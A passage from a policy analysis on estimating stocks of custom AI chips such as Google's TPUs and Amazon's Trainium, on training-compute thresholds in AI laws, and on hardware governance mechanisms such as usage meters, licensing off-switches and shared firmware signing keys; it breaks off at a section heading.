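Nvidia's own shipment figures provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Jensen Huang disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. The model's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Nvidia's figure, but its total is within 3%.

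The Hopper count matches Huang's figure well partly because Epoch AI adjusted its assumptions to fit. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, fixing a bug in the code pushed the count above Huang's figure, and Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly. That is reasonable, but it means Huang's disclosure is no longer an independent test of the model.

### Google's chips, from Broadcom's revenue

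Google doesn't publish TPU numbers, and a TPU that Google keeps has no sale price. But Google pays Broadcom for it, so Broadcom's accounts are the closest thing to a sales record. To count TPUs, Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, estimates how much of it came from custom accelerators and how much of that came from Google, and divides by a price per chip.

Since that price is secret, Epoch AI builds it up from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then adds Broadcom's profit margin:

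price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch AI considers margins of 50% and 65% plausible for Broadcom. If an Ironwood chip costs Broadcom $5,000 to make, it sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%. Epoch AI estimates the price at $9,800 to $14,700, with a median of $12,000. A semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000.

Broadcom's quarter from May to July 2026 shows how the uncertainties combine. Broadcom had $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue, of which 73%, or about $12.2 billion, came from custom accelerators for six customers, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026). HSBC forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. The calculation assumes that the true share for TPUs was between 65% and 90%, and that nearly all of them were Ironwoods. The right-hand column does the same calculation for $10 billion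 of Nvidia's GB200 revenue.

| | TPUs, May–July 2026 | Nvidia GB200, per $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue to start from | $12.2 billion | $10 billion |
| Share from this chip | 78% (65–90%) | 100% |
| Price per chip | $12,000 ($9,800–14,700) | $37,000 ($33,000–42,000) |
| Number of chips | 790,000 (630,000–1,000,000) | 270,000 (240,000–300,000) |
| Error | about 26% | about 13% |

The TPU price is uncertain by about 20% and the revenue share by about 16%. If the two errors are independent, the error in the TPU count is about 26% (√(20² + 16²)), twice the error in the Nvidia count. In practice, dividing Nvidia's revenue among its chip generations adds some error too, but Nvidia occasionally publishes a total that reveals it.

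Epoch AI's latest figures suggest that even the 26% is too optimistic. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs from July to September, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about 485,000 from April to June. Broadcom's quarter overlaps with both periods, and interpolating gives about 590,000 chips, which is below the whole range in the table. An average price of $16,000 would explain the difference. The price could be that high because memory has become more expensive, the newer TPUs contain more of it, and Broadcom may be selling Anthropic more than the bare chips. Alternatively, TPUs may have made up a smaller share of Broadcom's revenue, and the revenue alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

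The assumed mix of chip generations affects estimates of total compute more than estimates of chip numbers. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to newer TPU generations faster than Epoch had assumed. Epoch raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by about 5% and of their total compute by 36%. Any TPUs that Google gets through MediaTek wouldn't show up in Broadcom's revenue.

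### Amazon's chips, from satellites and one sentence

This method doesn't work well for Trainium, because Amazon does most of the design itself and its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from it than Broadcom does from TPUs. Epoch AI instead looked at two Amazon campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that the campuses had about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI scaled this up using guesses about what share of Anthropic's supply was at the two sites and what share of all Trainium2 capacity Anthropic used. It published the resulting total, 2.5 million, in January 2026.

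A month later Amazon told investors that it had "landed" more than 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to that figure. The 1.1 million chips it removed equal more than 700,000 H100s in computing power, about as much as Epoch AI attributes to the whole Indiana campus. One sentence from Amazon was therefore more useful for the estimate than the satellite work. However, "landed" could mean either delivered or running, and no outside auditor is known to have checked the number.

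A third method starts from the supply of components. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates how much of the world's advanced chip-making, memory and packaging capacity Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consumed in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It counts Broadcom's orders for the TPU as Google's. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year. Adding about 300,000 from 2024 gives 1.4 million, which is much closer to Amazon's figure than the satellite-based estimate was. This is only one forecast, but it supports the idea that a regulator with actual foundry and packaging records could count custom chips quite well.

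Power is a weaker guide to compute. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the size of its electrical connection limits how many it can run, but doesn't show which chips they are or whether the data centre is full.

### How much of the world's AI compute is custom

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents of the AI chips it tracks had been sold by the end of 2025, more than half of them that year. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total compute, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's provide another 3 or 4% and AMD's a few per cent, which leaves about 30% for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

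Recent sales point to a similar figure. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the world total for the third quarter of 2026 would be roughly 7 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom's TPUs, at 2 million, would make up more than a quarter of that total, before counting any Trainium. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) projects 27.8% for 2026, but that is a share of AI servers shipped, and servers differ a lot in speed.

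Epoch AI doesn't track Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, though most are probably older ones with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI thinks all the data-centre chips it doesn't track, including those of start-ups, make up less than 10% of the world's stock.

Ownership of the chips is harder to determine. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google had the most because of its TPUs. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. It allocates Nvidia's chips mostly by analysts' estimates of each buyer's share of Nvidia's revenue, and doesn't separately estimate how many chips were smuggled into China.

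Assigning every TPU to Google was a fair approximation in 2025, but it isn't any more. Toyo Keizai reports that Anthropic has already overtaken Google as Broadcom's largest customer, but *Broadcom hebt Prognose für KI-Umsatz deutlich an*, a Reuters report on cash.ch, says Broadcom expects this to happen in 2027. Epoch AI plans to revisit the allocation. Until it does, an outsider could count TPUs correctly and still attribute hundreds of thousands to Google that belong to someone else.

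A company may use chips that it does not own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, although it owns very little hardware. Outsiders can trace some of this use through cloud contracts, but no such contract shows how Google divides its chips between Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, and Search or advertising.

National totals are less affected by this problem, because a chip has to pass through customs even if the same company owns it on both sides of the border. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records and domestic production that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The exporting and importing countries each record a shipment, and their records can disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia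 recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with smuggling.

However, customs records show a shipment's value, not its computing power. At the prices Epoch AI gives, a billion dollars buys Google about 83,000 Ironwood TPUs, equivalent to over 190,000 H100s. The same amount spent on Nvidia's GB200 systems buys the equivalent of about 60,000 H100s. An analyst who mistook a shipment of TPUs for Nvidia chips would therefore understate its compute by a factor of about three.

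### Adding up unlike chips

An H100-equivalent is calculated from a chip's rated performance. Ratings are hard to compare when they use different number formats. Lupa.cz's *Podívejte se, co asi budí šéfa Nvidie ze spaní* lists the specifications of Google's two eighth-generation TPUs, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Google gives the 8t's peak speed for 4-bit numbers and the 8i's for 8-bit numbers. The table converts both to H100-equivalents, assuming that the 8t runs at half its 4-bit speed on 8-bit numbers, as is usual.

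| Measure | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised peak, trillion operations per second | 12,600 (4-bit) | 10,100 (8-bit) |
| TPP (speed × bit length) | 50,400 | 80,600 |
| H100-equivalents | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Most chips in one linked pod | 9,600 | 1,152 |

The 8t has the higher advertised speed, while the 8i's TPP is 60% higher. The 8t would presumably train a large model faster, because Google built it for that job and can link over eight times as many of them in a pod. But neither figure establishes this, and there seem to be no independent measurements.

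Outsiders have measured the training performance of some merchant chips. AMD's MI300X has a TPP of about 20,900, about a third higher than the H100's. But in December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis trained models on both and found the MI300X slower with the software that AMD had released to the public. Outsiders could run the same test on a TPU in Google's cloud, but not on an MTIA chip.

Software was a large part of AMD's problem, but memory and networking can also limit a chip's performance. To write each new token (a word or part of a word), a model has to read its weights and its record of the conversation from memory, and the chip's arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrive. During training, thousands of chips have to exchange results after each step, and a slow network leaves all of them idle.

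*Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) proposes a measure for Epoch AI that includes memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a long history, as happens with AI agents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that a GB300, from the Blackwell generation, has eight times the capacity of an H200 by this index, while the B300 chip inside it has only 3.4 times the H200's TPP. Blackwell chips make up about half of the world's peak compute but 73% of its capacity for this kind of work, and Ironwood provides about 14% of that capacity.

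The choice of measure also affects growth rates. Li (2026) calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for serving agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while peak compute grew 2.6 times. The new index is a model rather than a measurement. When Epoch AI checked it against a real system running the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput.

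H100-equivalents work best for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. They are a poor basis for an agreement limiting how many AI agents each country can run. Such an agreement would need a measure that includes memory, and both sides would have to know the memory and network specifications of chips their owners have never offered for sale.

### Operations in a training run

The second quantity, the compute that went into one model, follows from a simple formula:

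training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a training run achieves on average. Meta published enough data to calculate it for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on H100s in 2024. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵, so utilization was about 35%.

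A second method doesn't involve the chips at all. Each of the model's parameters (its weights) takes about two operations per token on the way forward through the network and four on the way back, when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which again gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation includes only those parameters. It needs further terms for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts and learns from the good ones.

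Google can use either method for Gemini, but outsiders can't, because Google hasn't published the model's parameters, tokens or chip-hours. Even if a source revealed that Google had trained a model for 90 days on one full pod of 9,216 Ironwoods, outsiders couldn't tell whether the run had passed 10²⁶ operations. It would have used 3.3 × 10²⁶ at peak speed, 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 40% utilization and 0.8 × 10²⁶ at 25%. If Google had trained in a 16-bit format at half the peak speed, the run would have needed about 60% utilization to reach 10²⁶.

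An outsider estimating the compute used in a training run on Nvidia chips can assume a typical utilization, based on figures published by companies such as Meta. There may be no published figures for a custom accelerator, and unless the chip itself meters its use, only the operator knows its utilization.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips. The use of Nvidia chips may help explain why the run's size is known, and xAI had also publicised the size of its cluster. The list seems to date from early 2026, and training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so a larger run has probably taken place since.

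### What the laws count

The laws that set training compute thresholds count operations on any chip, so a model trained on TPUs reaches a threshold at the same number of operations as one trained on GPUs.

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must disclose about compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Notice to the European Commission; compute and training time in the model's documentation |
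| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | No figure |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Apparently no figure |
| US proposal of September 2024 (never adopted) | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster capable of 10²⁰ a second | Quarterly reports on training runs and clusters |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, so the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow both methods of calculation and accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, which a company can produce for its own chips. The Commission can ask for the documentation, but when the developer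 also designed the chips and runs the data centre, all of it comes from one company.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations of training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It doesn't require them to report the amount. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The lack of compute reporting matters little for Google or OpenAI, whose biggest models almost certainly exceed the threshold. It would matter for a smaller developer near the threshold, because the state would have to find out some other way whether the law covered it.

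The RAISE Act came closest to treating chips differently. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models whose training had also cost more than $100 million, a cost that developers would have calculated from average published prices for cloud compute. There is a published price for renting a TPU but none for an MTIA chip. Later amendments brought the law close to California's and appear to have replaced the cost test with a revenue test.

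The thresholds in all of these training laws count an operation on 4-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, unlike TPP, which corrects for bit length. As developers move to shorter formats, their chips will therefore reach a legal threshold in less time.

Only the 2024 US proposal would have counted the stock of chips as well as training runs. BIS drafted it under President Biden's executive order on AI, using powers from the Defense Production Act. Every quarter, companies would have had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second and fast links between its machines. They would also have had to report their plans for the next six months and answer BIS's follow-up questions. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and BIS never completed the rule.

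The proposed cluster report would have covered custom chips because the duty to report fell on whoever acquired, developed or possessed the cluster. Google, for example, would have had to report a large group of TPUs in Iowa even if it had never sold or exported them. The monthly reports BIS now receives cover exports to five countries, while nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The proposal would still have missed clusters below its threshold, which equals about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, and BIS would have had to rely on the companies' own figures.

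The proposal also seems not to have fixed a bit length for its threshold of 10²⁰ operations. A full pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips has a peak of 1.21 × 10²⁰ in the 4-bit format that Google advertises, which is above the threshold, but only about 0.6 × 10²⁰ in 8-bit, which is below it. BIS would have had to choose a bit length before Google could know whether to report that pod.

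## Governance mechanisms built into chips from several designers

An outsider can't tell whether a training run on TPUs passed 10²⁶ operations without knowing how close to peak speed Google ran the chips. If each TPU counted its operations and signed the total, a regulator could have that total. Such a meter is one hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in a chip or its firmware (the chip's low-level code) that reports on, verifies or limits how the chip is used. Location checks are another, and the Chip Security Act would require something close to them.

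Two American reports from January 2024 started much of the current discussion. Researchers at RAND proposed offline licensing, in which a chip needs a regularly renewed permit to keep running, and the "fixed set", which limits how many chips can work together at high speed. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that export controls alone must be very broad to work, which hurts American firms, and that functions on the chip could help. Both reports dealt mainly with exported chips rather than chips that stay in the United States, such as a TPU in an Oregon data center.

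### What a chip can prove about itself

Most of the proposals build on the root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks its firmware. On Nvidia's H100 it works roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a unique secret key into each GPU and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks that Nvidia signed the firmware and loads nothing else. Engineers call this secure boot.
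3. As in a location check, the GPU signs a random number from an outsider, this time together with a fingerprint of the firmware it is running.
4. The outsider checks the signature, which shows that a genuine H100 is running that particular firmware.

The last two steps are remote attestation. A trusted execution environment also isolates code and data so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter them. A developer could train a model in such an environment and give an auditor a signed record of the software and data loaded into it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that the start-ups Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on this. The record covers only what ran inside the environment, so a developer could do forbidden training outside it.

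The other difficulty has been scale. In spring 2025 Nvidia's version worked on one server at a time, while a large training run uses thousands of GPUs. Nvidia has since advertised protection across a whole rack of its Rubin generation, but a rack holds only a small share of the GPUs in such a run.

### Permits and off-switches

A licensed chip doesn't need an internet connection, since its owner can deliver the signed licence by any route. In RAND's version, a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a similar scheme that unlocks processor features after purchase.

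James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a version that needs no new hardware. It estimates that a firmware update could bring licensing to existing chips within a year, if they have certain fairly common security features. Secure boot is an obvious one, and rollback protection also matters because it stops the owner from reinstalling older firmware that didn't require a licence. A skilled attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes defeat secure boot by disturbing the voltage as the chip checks the firmware's signature.

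Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, deals with that attack by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which controls some essential piece of logic. Every block goes through the same cycle:

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
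3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls, such as an adder or a switch that routes data.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The chip holds no secret key to steal, and an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the logic beside them.

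A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility study from the University of Chester, Ansari (2026) considers 40,000 tight for a block that is also protected against voltage attacks and against attackers who read its power use. Even at three times the size, the blocks would take only 1.5% of the chip's transistors. A bigger difficulty is that someone has to examine the chip's complete layout to make sure no useful path avoids the blocks.

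### Meters and limits on linking

A usage meter needs a counter, a secure place to run it and a key to sign the result, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The H100 already has counters for its operations and memory traffic, which Nvidia added for debugging. Ansari rates them the weakest basis for a meter because firmware can access them.

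To get a total for a model from trustworthy counts on each chip, a verifier would have to add up the counts from thousands of chips, confirm that none is missing, and separate the training run from the chips' other work that month. That requires a record of which chips exchanged data with each other.

Limits on linking chips act on the same connections. One proposal from a BIS request for comment would limit traffic between a chip and anything outside its authorised group, or pod, to less than 1 gigabyte a second, whereas an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In the first, a fixed pod, membership is permanent, which makes it awkward to replace a broken chip. In the second, an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with authorised chips, up to a number that a regulator can change.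 Encrypting the links would enforce either limit, because a chip without the right key couldn't read the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between neighbouring GPUs would use the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power.

Someone who compromised a few chips could use them as bridges between pods, because groups of chips training in parallel need to share only averaged updates. Developers are also learning to train with much less communication. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, with one run synchronising only every 38 minutes. Those models were far smaller than the leading ones, but the trend weakens any rule based on the need for fast links.

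### A second processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine several of these functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the rest of the system, reads the data and instructions passing between them, and can work with the guarantee processors on other chips. Together they could certify that a developer used fewer than a given number of operations to train a model, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model.

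Opening the enclosure wipes the secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, and the chip might stop working unless the processor's firmware is updated every three months. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of governments could set those rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the most distinctive benefits in agreements between states, where there may be no inspector that every party trusts.

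The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. It has to release up to 1,200 watts of heat from a current Nvidia chip while keeping tools out, and nobody can open it to replace a failed part. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules.

### Twenty mechanisms at four levels of readiness

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates each one's readiness on a four-point scale, and some have more than one rating because a simple version is ready but a secure one isn't.

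| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, no basic research | Software location checks, chip registries, attestation with commercial features |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, no working prototype | Usage meters, proof of training, flexHEGs, off-switches |
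| Speculative | A concept without a clear route | On-chip limits on linking, training runs that several governments must approve |

Nothing in the top row requires a change to the chip. The mechanisms that Ansari considers most important for a multilateral treaty are mostly in the bottom two rows. A domestic regulator can require a cloud company's records and prosecute it for false ones, but a treaty partner can't do that to a rival government, so the evidence has to come from the hardware itself. The rival also holds the chips, has laboratories that can take them apart, and won't accept a check that exposes its models. The security features on today's chips were built for a different purpose, to keep one cloud customer from reading another's data.

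Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof. A state might be able to edit the circuits of a few chips, but editing thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for traces of the attempt. A flaw introduced before manufacture would be more dangerous because it would appear in every chip.

These ratings are a single author's reading of the literature, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. For example, Petrie's one-year estimate for firmware licensing is compatible with the "requires R&D" rating only because Ansari assumes a determined physical attacker. Most of the evidence about accelerators also concerns the H100. A mechanism that is near-term on an Nvidia GPU may be further away on a TPU or a Trainium chip, whose security features are less well documented.

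### From an Nvidia GPU to a TPU

Firmware for an H100 won't run on a TPU, and the two chips differ in much more than their code. Some of the table's entries, including who signs Google's and Amazon's firmware, are inferred from who designs the chip.

| | Nvidia GPU | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security processor | Nvidia's, partly documented | Google's, little documented | Amazon's, little documented |
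| Firmware signed by | Nvidia | Google | Amazon |
| Usual operator | Many companies | Mostly Google | Mostly Amazon |
| Largest directly linked group | 72 GPUs in one rack, through central switches | 9,600 chips (TPU 8t), in a grid | 144 chips (Trainium3) |
| Card to the wider network | Nvidia's or the operator's | Google's choice | Amazon's own |
| Compiler | Nvidia's, with room for users' own low-level code | Google's | Amazon's |

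A rule written around one chip design can work badly for another, as the row on linked groups shows. If a regulator allowed fast links within each "pod" and restricted those outside it, Google could have more than 100 times as much tightly linked compute as a user of Nvidia racks. A rack of 72 of the newest Blackwell GPUs is equivalent to about 245 H100s, while a full pod of TPU 8t chips is equivalent to about 31,000. A fair limit would have to count computing power instead of pods. A TPU grid is also harder to seal. Petrie and Aarne note that a rack with central switches can carry a few spare chips to cover failures, whereas one dead chip in a TPU grid disrupts the routes around it.

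Governance mechanisms may be easier to implement on the TPU because of its compiler, which turns a developer's program into instructions for the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers could declare the structure of a computation so that the hardware can check it, or be allowed to use the hardware only through approved software tools. TPU programs normally go through Google's compiler, which has information about much of the computation before it runs, although Google's engineers can change it. Nvidia's customers have more ways to write their own low-level code.

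All three share much of their hardware. The chips use standard encryption and the same few kinds of high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC manufactures them. The companies that design and buy them have also begun to share a root of trust called Caliptra.

Caliptra is an open design that any company can build into a processor, GPU or other accelerator. Microsoft announced the project with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022, in *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*. In the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, Google vice president Partha Ranganathan said the aim was a component "that all of us can trust". The complete subsystem has about 1.64 million logic gates, according to Microsoft's *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). At four transistors a gate, that is less than 0.01% of the transistors in an H100.

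Adoption of Caliptra is harder to establish than support for it. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted early on that Microsoft and Google would require the technology in every computing, networking and memory-controller chip they bought from suppliers. By December 2025 no vendor had announced a product line with it, according to ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, which expected faster progress in 2026. Axiado says it has built Caliptra into a chip that manages servers. Antmicro's *Caliptra* lists Marvell, which does design work for Google and Amazon, among the wider community. CHIPS Alliance (2026), the open-hardware group that hosts the project, named Intel among the members speaking about it in October. Neither list includes Amazon or Broadcom. This proves little, but Broadcom's position matters because it is the design partner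 for TPUs, MTIA and Jalapeño.

Caliptra can identify a chip and show what firmware it loaded, but it doesn't count operations or limit links. Even if every designer adopted it, each would still have to build those functions for its own chip.

### How many designs, and how long

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia provides a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, so a mechanism on its two current generations, Blackwell and Rubin, would cover more than half of what companies are now buying. With Google's three current TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 added, six designs from three companies would cover roughly 90%. The rest comes from AMD, Huawei, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and various start-ups, so near-complete coverage might take a dozen designs or more. Huawei is the least likely of these companies to cooperate with a US rule.

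For mechanisms that need only firmware, the number of companies matters more than the number of chips, because each company probably reuses its security processor from one generation to the next. Three firms could then cover nine-tenths of new compute. A mechanism in the silicon has to go into every design, and the designs change every year or two.

The mechanism also has to be designed in early, because changing a chip after its final layout has gone to the foundry usually requires new masks, the stencils for printing the circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars and the delay at months. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the older chips would remain useful for leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. On those estimates, if every designer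 started in January 2027, the mechanism would come to cover frontier development sometime between late 2030 and late 2034.

Companies have been buying about 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. At that rate, two years after every new chip started to include a mechanism, chips with it would make up 84% of all the compute ever sold. That might be enough for statistics or most domestic regulation. It wouldn't be enough for a treaty, because the chips without the mechanism would include the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and a government could do a lot of secret training on a small share of those.

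### The company that holds the signing keys

A developer with its own chip can add governance mechanisms without persuading a supplier. Google could ask its own engineers to put a meter on its next TPU, while a company that buys GPUs depends on Nvidia to make that a priority.

Google may have its own reasons to want some of these functions. A leading model's weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and encrypted links and protected execution make them harder to steal. Petrie and colleagues expect this demand to pay for much of the early work on flexHEGs. Amazon is already developing custom network cards to encrypt all traffic between its servers. In November 2025, Google announced a service that runs Gemini on TPUs in protected enclaves and attests to them, so it has apparently solved part of the problem already.

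Protecting weights, however, doesn't require a chip to report its use accurately or let a regulator shut it off. To encourage features like these, CNAS recommended in December 2024 that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt exported chips that have them from new restrictions. The exemption would be worth a lot to Nvidia, which exports its chips, but would offer Google almost nothing for the TPUs it uses in the United States.

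The designer's control of the firmware is the bigger problem. Most of the literature concerns attackers who own the chip but didn't design it. Ansari, for instance, expects a company evading its obligations to attack weak firmware or licence checks, and considers signed firmware a good defence. Signing works against a company that runs Nvidia GPUs, because the company can't sign Nvidia's firmware and would need Nvidia's help to falsify a count. But Google presumably signs the TPU's firmware itself, so it could release a version that reports 60% of the true count, and secure boot would load it as genuine.

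Attestation would reveal that the firmware had changed, provided the outsider had a list of approved versions and knew what each one did. But Google also designed the part that produces the fingerprint, and Google vouches for the public keys, so an outsider would have to trust Google that a given key belongs to a TPU. Ansari treats tampering at the design stage as a threat from governments, but a company that designs and operates its own chips could do it too.

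The Caliptra specification from CHIPS Alliance has both the chip's manufacturer and its owner verify new firmware with separate signatures. When a cloud company buys a GPU, neither it nor the manufacturer can change the firmware alone. If one company both makes and owns the chip, it controls both signatures and can change the firmware without another company's approval.

#### Sharing the keys

An obvious remedy is to give one of the keys to another party. In Petrie's off-switch design, several independent parties would cooperate to issue licences. Different batches of chips would use different keys, and the public keys would be hardwired so that nobody could replace them after manufacture. OpenTitan, a root-of-trust project, already separates the roles of creator and owner in a single chip. In its *Ownership Transfer*, either the chip's creator or its previous owner endorses a new owner's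 keys. A regulator could have a similar role, although no AI chip seems to give it one.

Requiring a co-signer slows every firmware update, including urgent security fixes to chips that also run Google Search. A practical scheme would probably let Google control most of the firmware alone and require outside approval only for the meter and the code that protects it. Ansari rates control by several parties as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who should sign or what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. The keys also control only which code the chip loads, so they can't close a path around the meter that is built into the silicon.

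Keys that can stop a chip are a target for attackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that off-switches would be backdoors, and recalls that in 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the US government's Clipper chip after assurances that it was secure. An attacker who destroyed the licensing keys for a single company's accelerators could halt much of that company's business at once. Petrie proposes encrypted backups in several places and licences that last for days. These measures would protect against an outage better than against theft of the keys.

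#### Opening the design

Publishing the design lets outsiders look for hidden functions, and Caliptra and OpenTitan show that companies will do this for a root of trust. Petrie and Aarne would also compare physical scans of randomly chosen chips with the published design. They suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on any result that two of them agree on, though each extra processor is another possible source of sabotage.

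The scans needn't cover many chips. If 1% of a batch had an altered circuit, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip 95% of the time. At Epoch AI's estimated price for an Ironwood, the sample would cost $3.6 million, and imaging circuits this small would cost much more. The sample must be random, which is hard to ensure when a company keeps the chips it designs, because only that company can hand them over. An auditor could draw the sample at the packaging plant, before Google takes delivery.

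Google can publish the design of a small root of trust without telling competitors much about the rest of the TPU, which would stay secret. An auditor of embedded off-switches would need the chip's complete layout, which Google can't publish.

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a technical committee of the four founding companies controls the shared design and decides major issues by a three-quarters vote. All four design AI chips, so a feature for regulators would need the support of three companies that it might bind. A government could make its own version of the code, which is free to use, but it would then have to get designers to adopt it.

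#### Outside review

NCC Group (2023), an independent security consultancy, assessed Caliptra in August and September 2023 under an Open Compute Project programme, and other firms have since checked parts of the design mathematically. Microsoft, which helped design Caliptra, engaged NCC Group for the work. That arrangement is normal in the industry and suits a review that looks for flaws an outsider could exploit, but someone other than the client would need to pay for a review of whether the client itself could cheat.

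Reviews also go out of date as new versions come out. The CHIPS Alliance released version 2.1 in October 2025, and work on 2.2 followed (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). A regulator would have to link each review to the chips in use, perhaps by having the foundry confirm that the layout it received is the one the reviewer approved. TSMC could do this for all the main custom chips, and it is one of the few companies outside Google that handles the TPU's final layout.

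### Devices outside the chip

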